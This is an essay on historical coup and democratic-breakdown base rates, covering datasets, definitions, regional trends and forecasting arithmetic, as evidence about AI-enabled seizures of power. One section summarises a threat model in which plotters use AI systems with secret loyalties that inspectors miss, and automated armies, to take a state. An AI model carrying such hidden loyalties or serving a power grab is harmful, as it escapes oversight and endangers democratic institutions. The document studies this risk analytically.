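# Historical rates of coups and democratic breakdown as evidence about AI-enabled seizures of power

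## What a base rate is and which events are being counted

A coup d'état is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. Political scientists have lists of coups that go back to 1950. They keep similar records of slower changes, in which an elected leader weakens the courts, the parliament and the press until the country is no longer a democracy. They did most of this work to explain why some governments fall and others last. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence now use the same records to estimate how likely it is that one person or a small group will use advanced AI to take over a state, which they call an AI-enabled coup.

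No one has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the closest available record is of people seizing states without AI. A forecaster can use that record to get a starting estimate and some idea of which countries are fragile. It is harder to judge whether the estimate will still be useful once machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, and people disagree about this.

### Rates, reference classes and priors

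A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Coup researchers usually count cases in country-years, so ten countries observed for thirty years make 300 country-years. The online text *Coups and Regimes*, which relies on the coup list of the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, gives 491 coups since 1950 in over 12,000 country-years, or about 4%. About half of the 491 succeeded, so the rate of successful coups is roughly 2%.

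The base rate depends on the reference class. In the test data of Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*, attempts occurred in only 1.2% of cases. Rates differ partly because classes cover different periods. The Economist's *How to predict a coup* noted in 2019 that coups have become rarer, so a class that reaches back to the 1950s includes many years unlike the present. The choice of countries also matters. Someone who wants a rate for the United States could use all countries, only democracies, or only rich democracies that have lasted a century. Each step makes the cases more similar to the United States but leaves fewer coups to count, until the rate is based on a handful of events or none. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem, and it is worst for events without precedent.

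A prior is the probability someone holds before weighing the specific evidence about the case at hand. Forecasters often adopt a base rate as their prior, so people use the two terms interchangeably. But anyone who counts events from the same list with the same definitions will get the same base rate, while choosing a prior takes judgement. A forecaster may start from a different number because they think the past overstates the risk or the list leaves out the relevant cases.

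### Four different events

A rate is of little use unless readers know which event it counts. The term "seizing power" often covers four kinds of event, which occur at different rates.

An attempt is a coup that someone launches, whether or not it succeeds. In July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government and failed within about a day, which counts as one attempt and no successes.

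A success is an attempt that removes the executive, as when Myanmar's military took power in 2021. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, places that coup among the steepest one-year falls in democracy since 2000. The forecaster efosong (2024), writing on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, noticed that Powell and Thyne's dataset counts a coup as successful only if it survives for seven days, while the site's question had no such condition. A junta that collapsed on the third day would have counted as a "yes" on the site but as a failure in the dataset, so a forecaster who used the dataset's rate unadjusted would start a little too low.

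In a gradual takeover, which political scientists call executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on his or her own power step by step, often by legal means. Turkey is an example. Nord and colleagues name Turkey and Russia as countries where the decline of democracy ended because it had succeeded in producing a stable autocracy. A forecaster with only a list of coups would find Turkey's failed 2016 attempt and miss the change of regime. A self-coup falls between a coup and a gradual takeover. In a self-coup, a sitting leader moves suddenly and illegally against the bodies that check his or her power. V-Dem's recent example is Tunisia.

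A count of successful coups does not measure how long the new rulers hold power. Omar al-Bashir took power in Sudan through a coup in 1989 and stayed until he was forced out in April 2019, but his coup counts as one success, the same as a coup whose leaders lost power after a month. How long one ruler stays also differs from regime durability, which is how long the regime itself lasts. Sudan was still an autocracy in 2025, six years after Bashir's departure.

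The chance of a lasting seizure of power by coup in a given year is the chance of an attempt, times the chance that it succeeds, times the chance that the successful plotter then holds on to power. With the figures above, 4% times one half gives a 2% annual chance of a successful coup. If, hypothetically, one in five successful plotters were still in power ten years later, the rate of coups with that outcome would be 0.4% a year, a tenth of the rate of attempts. Gradual takeovers have their own rate, which adds to the total risk. Many apparent disagreements about the risk are differences over which of these rates people mean.

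### Compounding and updating

Two calculations come up again and again in this field. The first turns a yearly rate into a rate for a longer period. Suppose the chance of a coup in some country is 0.3% a year. The chance of getting through one year without a coup is 0.997, and the chance of getting through thirty years in a row is 0.997 multiplied by itself thirty times, which is 0.914. The chance of at least one coup is what remains:

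1 − 0.997^30 = 0.086, or 8.6%.

Adding up thirty years of 0.3% gives 9%, which is close to the compounded figure. Addition is less accurate at larger rates. At 4% a year, it gives an impossible 120% over thirty years, while compounding gives 71%. Small differences in the yearly rate also become large over thirty years. If the forecaster had picked a reference class with a rate of 3% instead of 0.3%, the thirty-year risk would be 60% instead of about 9%.

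The same arithmetic works across countries within a single year. Good Authority's statistical forecast, *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017*, notes that ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one attempt on average. If the ten risks are independent, the chance of no attempt in any of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A year with no attempts is therefore weak evidence against such a forecast, and one coup in a country with a 10% risk is not very surprising.

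Compounding in this simple form is accurate only if the risk stays the same from year to year and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither is true of coups. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, written by students at the London School of Economics, reports that roughly half of the world's countries have had at least one coup since 1950. The 12,000 country-years, divided among some 200 countries, come to 60 years each. If every country had run the average 4% risk of an attempt in each of those years, about 91% of them would have had at least one. With the 2% rate for successes, the figure would be 70%. The real share is well below both because some countries have had many coups and others none. The worldwide average therefore overstates the risk for countries that have never had a coup and understates it for those that have had several. The risk also changes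 over time within a country. The students' own analysis, of 150 countries over four decades, found that rapid political and economic shifts predict coups more reliably than long-run levels alone.

The second calculation is Bayes' rule, which gives the size of the change that new evidence should make to a prior. It is easiest in odds. Odds are the chance that something happens set against the chance that it does not, so a probability of 4% is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The rule is then a single multiplication:

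posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. Suppose a forecaster starts from a prior of 4% for a coup attempt in the coming year, then learns that the head of the army has publicly refused an order from the president. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that such a refusal precedes 30% of attempts and occurs in 5% of years without one. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 24 by 6 gives odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%.

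The result depends heavily on the starting point. With a prior of 0.3%, the same news, with the same ratio of 6, raises the probability only to 1.8%. Two forecasters can agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still end up a factor of ten apart because they chose different reference classes. A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice, for example by taking the base rate from countries with mutinous armies and then multiplying the odds by 6 because this army is mutinous.

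Researchers could in principle estimate the ratio for a mutiny from past cases. Advanced AI has played no part in any past coup, so forecasters have to base the ratio for AI on an argument about how coups work.

### Democracies and autocracies

The choice of reference class depends largely on types of government. The most common scheme is V-Dem's, which sorts countries into four types using ratings from several thousand country experts. Nord and colleagues give the definitions, along with the numbers for the end of 2025.

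| Regime type | What sets it apart | Countries, end of 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive; basic freedoms of expression and association absent | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia, Sudan |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive take place, but freedoms and the fairness of the vote fall short | 57 | Hungary, India, Russia |
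| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association | 56 | Brazil, Poland, United States |
| Liberal democracy | Everything an electoral democracy has, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Denmark, Japan, Uruguay |

"Liberal" here refers to limits on what an elected government can do, not to a position on the left or right. Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2025) describes these limits in terms of individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and an executive that the legislature and courts hold in check. A leader attempting a gradual takeover will usually try to weaken those limits first, while elections continue.

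V-Dem's researchers call any substantial decline in democracy autocratization, wherever it starts. They call it backsliding when it starts in a democracy, and they record a democratic breakdown when a backsliding country drops from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. The United States fell from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, which is backsliding without breakdown. Counting breakdowns depends on telling electoral democracies from electoral autocracies, and some countries are hard to classify. Nord and colleagues put 13 electoral democracies so close to the line that they may be autocracies, and 8 electoral autocracies so close that they may be democracies. Their best estimate is 87 democracies, but the true number could be anything from 74 to 95. For a country near the line, a small error in the ratings can create a breakdown in the data or hide one.

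### What an AI-enabled coup is supposed to be

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI to do work that used to need many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is the fullest statement of the idea. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they would have three advantages that earlier plotters lacked: AI workers and weapons loyal to one person alone, AI systems with secret loyalties that inspectors fail to find, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought thinks history applies only in part, because every past coup needed human soldiers to cooperate.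 On its view, established democracies have had few coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, and this would not protect them against an army of machines. Forethought still draws on the historical record, pointing out that small forces have often been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. In Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, 60 troops deposed the president, and in Ghana in 1981, ten soldiers carried out the coup. Forethought also expects AI to make familiar kinds of coups and backsliding more likely, even in countries that never automate their armies.

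The historical rate of takeovers is a sensible prior for a seizure of power by a president who uses AI to draft legal pretexts, watch opponents and replace reluctant officials, and the dispute in that case is over the likelihood ratio. But someone who accepts Forethought's reasoning has no historical rate to adjust for a coup by an automated army, because none of the 12,000 country-years includes such an army.

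## Coup attempts since 1950 and how they are counted

The 4% annual rate of coup attempts comes from one list, and a second list gives nearly 7%. Their compilers agree on most famous cases but disagree about plots that were never carried out, leaders who shut down their own parliaments, and plotters who held the capital for three days.

### What goes on each list

The 4% comes from Powell and Thyne's list of coups, published in 2011 in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and updated since. They combined 14 earlier datasets, checked the resulting 1,259 alleged coups, and excluded almost two-thirds. The excluded cases included 171 with no evidence that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had moved openly against the government, and 153 in which rebels did the fighting.

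Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because these are hard to verify and because governments invent them to justify repression. The target must be the chief executive, so they count a police revolt in Nepal over bad food rations as a mutiny. The people behind the attempt must belong to the state, which rules out the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 but keeps the 1953 coup in Iran, which Iranians carried out with the CIA's help. Civilian officials can qualify, since ministers often start a coup and the army decides later whether it will work. A list of only military coups would miss many failed attempts. Powell and Thyne also excluded 52 self-coups.

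Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By that test the Soviet hardliners who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed, and so did the officers behind Sudan's 1971 coup, as efosong points out. Powell and Thyne considered defining success by whether the plotters installed a government of their choosing. But that requires knowing what the plotters wanted, and some don't want to govern. For example, the leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup held elections and barred members of the military from running.

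The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses looser rules. Its list runs from 1945 to early 2026 and has 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It counts a coup as realized once the targeted leader can no longer direct the government, even if the plotters do not take over, and sets no minimum number of days. The list also includes self-coups. Without the conspiracies, it has 880 attempts, compared with 491 in a recent version of Powell and Thyne's dataset, and nearly twice as many successes.

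The Center for Systemic Peace, a research group that also rates how democratic governments are, lists forceful seizures of power by ruling or political elites. Powell and Thyne use a similar definition but rejected 124 of the 434 events they took from that list, most often because nobody had gone beyond plotting. Colpus, a dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright published in 2021, separates coups that replace a whole regime from coups that replace only its leader. The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* makes the same distinction for autocracies between 1970 and 2006. Of the 78 successful coups it lists, 40 changed only the leader. The other 38 are the more relevant count for someone worried about a plotter who remakes the state.

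The lists also draw on one another. Powell and Thyne used the Systemic Peace list as one of their 14 sources, and the Center for Systemic Peace added cases from Powell and Thyne's list in 2011. The Cline Center also started from the Systemic Peace list, among others, and added Powell and Thyne's events. In January 2025 and February 2026 it added another 161 events, of which 66 were ones Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 came from its check of Colpus. Agreement between lists is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. The recorded coup rate for a past decade, such as the 1960s, can also rise when researchers recheck old lists.

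### Rates by period and region

Powell and Thyne's website gives no running total, but their file held 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, when Zhu (2024) loaded it in May 2024 for *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*. The 4% rate is based on those 491 attempts. Cline's list covers roughly 12,700 country-years, with rates of 6.9% for attempts and 3.7% for successes.

Coups have become much less frequent than these averages suggest. Powell and Thyne count 457 attempts and 227 successes through 2010, but only 34 attempts and 18 successes in the next 13 years. With about 195 countries, those 13 years account for roughly 2,600 of the 12,000 country-years.

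| Period | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per country-year | Successes per country-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | about 4.9% | about 2.4% |
| 2011–May 2024 | 34 | 18 | about 1.3% | about 0.7% |

The recent rates almost match the 1.2% and 0.7% in the test data of Predictive Heuristics. A forecaster who starts from 4% for the coming year is using an average raised by the high rates of the 1960s and 1970s.

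Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s. Zhu counts 18 in 1966, when there were about 130 independent countries, a rate of around 14 attempts per 100 countries. Six years of that decade had 11 or more attempts each. Powell and Thyne's series has smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, and none of the 15 busiest years falls after 1991. Good Authority puts the average since 2001 at two to four attempts a year, down from five to ten, and its forecasters did not know why it fell. The low point was 2018, when The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018* reported none.

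Better reporting can't explain the decline in coup attempts, because if newspapers missed attempts in the 1950s and 1960s, the true decline was steeper than the recorded one. Powell and Thyne checked whether the alleged coups they could not verify clustered in particular periods or regions, and found no statistically significant pattern.

Their regional figures, for 1950 to 2010, are as follows.

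| Region | Attempts | Successes | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 87 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 70 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 33 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 33 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 4 | 33.3% |

Africa's lead partly reflects its large number of countries. A rough count of the independent states in each year gives about 2,400 country-years for Africa, 1,800 for the Americas and 2,000 for Europe. That puts attempts at about 7% a year in Africa, 8% in the Americas and 0.6% in Europe, and successful coups at about 3.6%, 3.9% and 0.2%. Latin America was as coup-prone as Africa over those six decades as a whole, but it became less so over time. All 23 of Bolivia's attempts, the most of any country, came before 1985. A region's history is therefore a poor guide to its future once conditions there have changed, and this applies to Europe's low rate too.

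The success rate of coups has stayed near one half, but it applies only to the plots that people chose to launch. Zhu argues that plotters act when they expect to win, and that if they would gain as much from victory as they would lose from failure, they need odds better than even. That assumption understates the loss, since failure often means prison or death. The record also doesn't quite fit the argument. If every plotter had waited for better than even odds and judged them correctly, the average success rate would be above 50%, but it is 49.9%. Venezuela's plotters failed in all 13 of their attempts. Still, if plotters weigh their chances, anything that improves those chances will raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

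### The African coups since 2020

The decline stopped in Africa in 2020. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025) lists nine successful coups in seven countries from 2020 to the end of 2023: two each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and one each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. Chad's inclusion is debatable. After rebels killed its president in 2021, the army dissolved the government and installed his son, which the constitution did not allow, but the US government declined to call it a coup.

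No further coup succeeded until October 2025, when an elite unit of Madagascar's army seized power and President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. Guinea-Bissau's military took over six weeks later. Soldiers attempted coups in Benin in December 2025 and in Niger in August 2026, but both failed. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) adds a reported attempt in Mali in August 2025, after which the junta arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel. It also lists a plot in Burkina Faso in January 2026. Cline could list the Burkinabè plot as a conspiracy, while Powell and Thyne would count it only if someone had openly moved against the government.

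That makes eleven successes in under seven years, or about 1.6 a year. Powell and Thyne's list has 104 successful coups in Africa between 1960 and 2024, according to efosong, which is also 1.6 a year. The recent wave has returned the continent to its long-run average after two quieter decades, so a forecaster would see a surge when comparing it with those decades but not with the whole period since 1960.

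Some of these coups may have helped cause later ones. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), describes a feedback loop in countries where armies fight long insurgencies. Officers take power and promise security, the war goes on, and frontline soldiers who suffer its losses turn on the new rulers. General Abdourahamane Tchiani used the government's failure against jihadists to justify his 2023 coup in Niger. The soldiers who rose against him three years later included men from the front where jihadists had inflicted some of the heaviest losses.

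### Cases that test the definitions

The Niger rising of 29 August 2026 was either a mutiny or a coup attempt. Soldiers blocked access to the presidential palace and state television in the capital, Niamey. Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, cites a security source who said that rebel soldiers had tried to enter the palace and the presidential guard had pushed them back. The defence minister said soldiers had taken hostages at a barracks and fired on "certain sensitive sites". Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the answer depends on whether the soldiers meant to unseat Tchiani. Powell and Thyne tentatively added the event as a coup attempt the same day and promised to code the outcome within a week, the time their seven-day rule requires. They also announced substantial revisions to the whole list, so the totals above will change.

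Guinea-Bissau's 2025 coup is harder to classify. On 26 November, three days after an election that both main candidates claimed to have won, the military ousted President Umaro Sissoco Embaló before officials could announce the results. Embaló announced the coup himself. allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) reports that the opposition and outside observers suspected him of staging it to avoid defeat, which he denies. If he did, the event began as a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne would exclude. But the generals have since purged his allies, and according to the Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026), they have postponed a vote they first promised within a year. The army ended up in power whoever planned the coup, so "successful coup" is the better label.

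Version 2.2.1 of the Cline Center's dataset, released on 10 February 2026, mistakenly marked the coup as a conspiracy. The Cline Center withdrew the files and published a corrected version a week later. Anyone who filtered out conspiracies before the correction would have missed one of the two successful African coups of 2025.

The Cline Center's classification of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 shows how much a definition can matter for a single country. The center first classified the attack as an attempted dissident coup, its category for attempts by discontented groups outside the armed forces and the executive. PolitiFact reported at the time that the center would add a second label, attempted auto-coup (its term for a self-coup), if there were clear evidence of executive involvement. The Cline Center (2022) added that label in December 2022. Its director told the Illinois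 News Bureau that two years of investigation, including by the House of Representatives, had produced credible evidence that President Trump was actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress.

Powell and Thyne's definition requires an attempt to unseat the sitting executive. The January 6 attack falls outside it, however strong the evidence against Trump is, because he was the sitting executive and the crowd wanted to keep him in office. For the United States alone, Cline counts one attempt in 81 years, or 1.2% a year, and Powell and Thyne count none. Neither number is much use by itself. But Powell and Thyne's list is the most widely used, and by design it excludes the kind of event that concerns people who worry about a president using AI to stay in power.

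### The chance of at least one coup in a year

Forecasters often need the chance of at least one coup somewhere, and they usually get it from the Poisson distribution, a formula for counting events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Call the average number of coups per period λ. Cut the period into n tiny slices, each with a λ/n chance of a coup. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as the slices shrink, where e is about 2.718. So:

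chance of at least one coup = 1 − e^(−λ).

Africa had 104 successful coups between 1960 and September 2024, an average of 1.6 a year. Under a Poisson model, that rate gives an 80% chance of at least one coup in a year. Over six months, the expected number is 0.8 and the chance is 55%. Halving the yearly 80% would give 40%, which is too low because a year with a coup in each half counts once in the yearly figure but twice in the half-yearly one.

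The same formula gives the chance of at least one successful coup somewhere in the world in a given year. Powell and Thyne's 245 successes since 1950 average 3.3 a year, which gives a chance of 96%. Since 2011, their average is 1.3 a year and the chance is 74%, which corresponds to only 0.7% for the average country. Cline's 472 realized coups since 1945 average 5.8 a year, which makes a year without one almost impossible.

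For Africa, efosong also skipped the formula and counted how many past six-month periods had at least one successful coup. The results depend on the start year and the dataset.

| Start year | Powell and Thyne, from then to 2024 | Powell and Thyne, that decade only | Cline, from then to 2024 | Cline, that decade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 53% | 65% | 66% | 80% |
| 1970 | 51% | 67% | 64% | 82% |
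| 1980 | 48% | 67% | 59% | 70% |
| 1990 | 43% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 2000 | 39% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| 2010 | 42% | 29% | 53% | 45% |
| 2020 | 85% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

If the two halves of a year are independent, a 39% chance over six months becomes 63% over a year, 66% becomes 88%, and 85% becomes 98%. Moving the start year from 2000 to 2020 changes the figures more than switching datasets does, but the 2020 row is based on fewer than ten half-years. Cline's figures are higher in nearly every row, mainly because it defines success more loosely. Self-coups add little, since Cline records fewer than ten successful ones in Africa since 1960.

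Counting periods directly also tests the formula's assumption that coups are independent. If coups cluster, as Ben Hammou's feedback loop would cause them to, more periods have no coup than the formula predicts. Since 1960, the observed share of periods with a coup has been slightly lower than the formula's result, at 53% against 55% for Powell and Thyne and 66% against about 70% for Cline. The gap is small, so the formula is a reasonable approximation for Africa as a whole. It would be much less accurate for a single country like Mali, where one coup followed another within a year.

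After considering the table, efosong forecast a 48% chance of a coup in the six months from late September 2024. RAND's forecasters as a group gave a lower final forecast, 28%, for April to October 2025. That was close to the 29% based on the 2010s in Powell and Thyne's list. If they had used the rate since 1960, they would have started from 53%. The coup in Madagascar came after their final forecast.

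## Why successful coups are so rare in rich, long-lived democracies

On Powell and Thyne's list, successful coups are much rarer in Europe than in Africa. European countries were richer on average, and many had been democracies for longer. Political scientists have tried to work out which of these differences matters and how much either would protect a country like the United States.

### Income

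Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that the chance of a coup depended heavily on income. Coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the richest, according to a summary by Przeworski and Limongi (1997) in *Modernization*. Londregan and Poole allowed for the possibility that coups keep countries poor as well as that poverty makes coups more likely, and found little evidence that a coup slows later growth. They also found that one coup makes further coups more likely, which they call the coup trap. Their data probably include some events that were not coups, because their source also covers seizures of power by groups outside the government, as Powell and Thyne point out.

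Przeworski and Limongi counted how often democracies ended, by coup or otherwise, in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They measured income per head in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per head | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Breakdowns per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
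| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, where income per head was $6,055, about a third of the American figure in 1990. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that income without a breakdown.

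Przeworski and Limongi drew the line at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, so there could be no breakdowns above it. If they had drawn it at $6,000, they would have counted one breakdown above it in 740 years, or 0.14% a year. The steady decline in the breakdown rate down the table is better evidence that income matters than the lack of breakdowns above the line.

Some richer democracies have since fallen. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, gives Hungary's income when it lost its democratic status in 2018 as $26,000 and Turkey's that year as $19,000, both in 2011 prices. Argentina's $6,055 in 1985 prices comes to about $12,500 in 2011 prices, since American prices roughly doubled in between. Elected leaders ended democracy in both Hungary and Turkey without a military coup. The income line has held up much better for coups than for democratic breakdown in general.

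Przeworski and Limongi argued that growing richer does not turn dictatorships into democracies, and that rich countries are mostly democratic because democracies survive there once they appear. Much of the criticism concerns the first claim, about how democracies begin. Boix and Stokes (2003) dispute it, as do Epstein, Bates and colleagues (2005) in *Democratic Transitions*, who also object to sorting all governments into two types. On how democracies last, Aleman and Yang call economic development "by far the best guarantor" of a democracy's resilience.

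*Income and Democracy* (2009) raises the more serious problem that some other factor may determine both a country's type of government and its capacity to grow. If reliable courts, for example, produce both wealth and stable democracy, then income is only a marker for them. Forecasters could still use income to predict breakdown, but suddenly becoming rich would not in itself protect a country. Oil wealth may be such a case. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil, and Treisman found that large oil and gas revenues were associated with a higher risk of breakdown, though only in one of his four sets of democracy ratings.

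### Age and consolidation

Political scientists call a democracy consolidated when its risk of breakdown has fallen and stays low. Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, treated consolidation as something researchers must infer because they cannot observe it directly. He used a model to look for a point in a democracy's life when the risk drops sharply and stays low, and applied it separately to military coups and to takeovers by elected leaders.

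*The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), a summary of its author's own research, reports that a democracy's annual risk of a coup falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about twenty years. Over thirty years, those rates amount to risks of 60% and 14%. The research found no such decline for takeovers by elected leaders. Coups ended 55 of the 90 democracies that broke down between 1789 and 2008, and elected leaders ended 27. The 1 in 200 figure is an average that includes poor countries, so it is probably too high for a rich one.

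Treisman combined income, the age of the democracy, economic growth, past breakdowns and the politics of neighbouring countries in one model, then used it to estimate the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States in the latest year with data. He repeated this with each of four ratings of democracy. The thirty-year figures below are based on a constant yearly risk.

| Rating | What counts as a breakdown | US risk per year | Over 30 years |
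|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Falling below 6 on a scale from −10 to +10 | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| V-Dem | Becoming an autocracy | 0.07% | 2.1% |
| Freedom House | Losing the status "free" | 0.6% | 17% |
| Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy | Failing its test for competitive elections | 0.00002% | 0.0006% |

These estimates cover breakdowns of every kind, so the risk from coups alone should be lower. The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest, and Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers seriously. He puts more weight on comparisons. On the Polity data, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. An earlier version, published by Good Authority, gave 78 and 203 times. No democracy has failed with an estimated risk as low as the American one, and the lowest among those that failed was 0.21%,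 for Greece in 1949.

The United States is richer and older than any democracy that has failed, so its estimated risk of breakdown depends on the shape of the curve Treisman fitted to other countries. To test whether past patterns hold, he fitted a simpler model, using only income and the state's administrative capacity, to data up to 1999 and compared its predictions with what happened from 2000 to 2018. The predictions were close on three of the democracy ratings. On V-Dem's rating, the model predicted 19 breakdowns and 40 occurred. Adding economic growth and democratic history raised the prediction to 46.

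The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), also rates the American risk as extremely low. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that this approach misses the danger, and that older theories of democratic stability, which rested on detailed history, would have pointed to the risk of backsliding in the United States. Svolik's results also leave room for backsliding, since he found that age protects democracies from military coups but not from takeovers by their own leaders.

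### Wealth, habit, armies and selection

Przeworski and Limongi explain the effect of wealth by the choice each political group faces between accepting election results, which gives it a share of national income, and fighting for a dictatorship, which destroys part of the economy but gives the winner all of the income. Extra income matters less to people who already have a lot, so a group gains less from winning in a rich country. A rich economy also takes longer to recover from the fighting.

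The argument requires the gain from seizing all of a country's income to shrink as the country gets richer, which happens only if wellbeing levels off faster than the logarithm of income. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm, in which case going from half of national income to all of it adds as much wellbeing in a rich country as in a poor one. Przeworski and Limongi admit that their explanation is hard to prove rigorously. They tested whether income was merely standing in for education, and found that more schooling helps democracies survive but that income has a much stronger effect.

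Another explanation is that after several peaceful changes of government, politicians and officers come to expect the next one and plan their careers around it. This fits Svolik's finding that coups become rarer as democracies age, but the attitudes involved are hard to measure. Treisman reanalysed a broad study of public support for democracy and found that falling support predicted democratic decline in electoral democracies but had no effect in liberal ones. He also reanalysed a study of political leaders in 20 Latin American countries. The original study had linked leaders' hostility to democracy with breakdowns and found no effect of income. When Treisman removed Argentina and Uruguay, the effect of leaders' attitudes disappeared, and breakdowns were less likely in richer countries.

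Argentina and Uruguay had five breakdowns in that study. Before each one, the army held radical views and preferred dictatorship, and soldiers carried out four of them. This supports the idea that a democracy's safety depends mostly on its army. Scholars of civil-military relations have long argued that officers with professional training and control over their own affairs leave politics to civilians. But professional armies have also staged coups. Chile's had a reputation for staying out of politics until it overthrew the government in 1973.

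Democratic institutions may not stop a coup once it is under way. *Coup d'Etat and Democracy* finds that limits on executive power do not reduce the number of coup attempts, and that attempts against democracies are much more likely to succeed than attempts against other regimes. It attributes this higher success rate to elected leaders having less freedom to repress their rivals in advance. If this is right, successful coups are rare in rich, old democracies mainly because hardly anyone attempts them.

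Selection could produce the same pattern without any country becoming safer. A country that has a coup drops out of the class of long-lived democracies, and if it becomes a democracy again, its age starts from zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 countries become democracies. Half have a 5% risk of a coup each year, half have a 0.1% risk, and these risks never change. The average annual risk at the start is about 2.6%. After fifty years, only about 4 of the 50 high-risk democracies would have avoided a coup, compared with about 48 of the 50 low-risk ones, and the average annual risk among the survivors would be under 0.5%.

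Treisman's results suggest that some countries are more prone to breakdown than others. In the Polity data, each past breakdown multiplied the risk of a coup by about 12 and the risk of a takeover by an elected leader by about 3.5. If older democracies were safer only because the fragile ones had already failed, the average risk would fall gradually with age. Svolik instead found a sudden drop at around twenty years, but he built his model to look for a drop at a single point, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

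Which explanation is right hardly matters for next year's forecast, because a democracy that has lasted a century is probably one of the solid ones. It matters more over a longer period, because if selection explains the pattern, a country's age will not protect it if the conditions that made it solid change.

### Cases that test the pattern

Greece in 1967 ($3,176 per head) and Chile in 1973 ($3,957) were both well below the income line when soldiers took power. Chile had held regular elections for about forty years, which counts against the idea that age protects a democracy. Treisman's model still put its risk of breakdown in 1972 at 11%.

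France in 1958 is much harder to classify. That May, officers and settlers in Algeria, then under French rule, rebelled against the government in Paris. Paratroopers landed in Corsica, and the army threatened to move on the capital. Under this threat of a coup, parliament legally made Charles de Gaulle prime minister and let him draw up a new constitution. Polity records a democratic breakdown, while Treisman leaves the case out of his count of how democracies end because it fits none of his categories. Przeworski and Limongi do not list France among the fallen democracies. It is also unclear how old French democracy was. France had been a democracy for nearly ninety years, or for fewer than fifteen if the count restarts after the German occupation.

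In April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. He went on television and radio to forbid soldiers to obey the generals, most conscripts refused to follow them, and the revolt collapsed within days. A coup attempt in Spain in 1981 also failed. On 23 February, about 200 Civil Guards stormed parliament during a vote for a new prime minister. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform that night to defend the constitution, and the plotters surrendered the next day.

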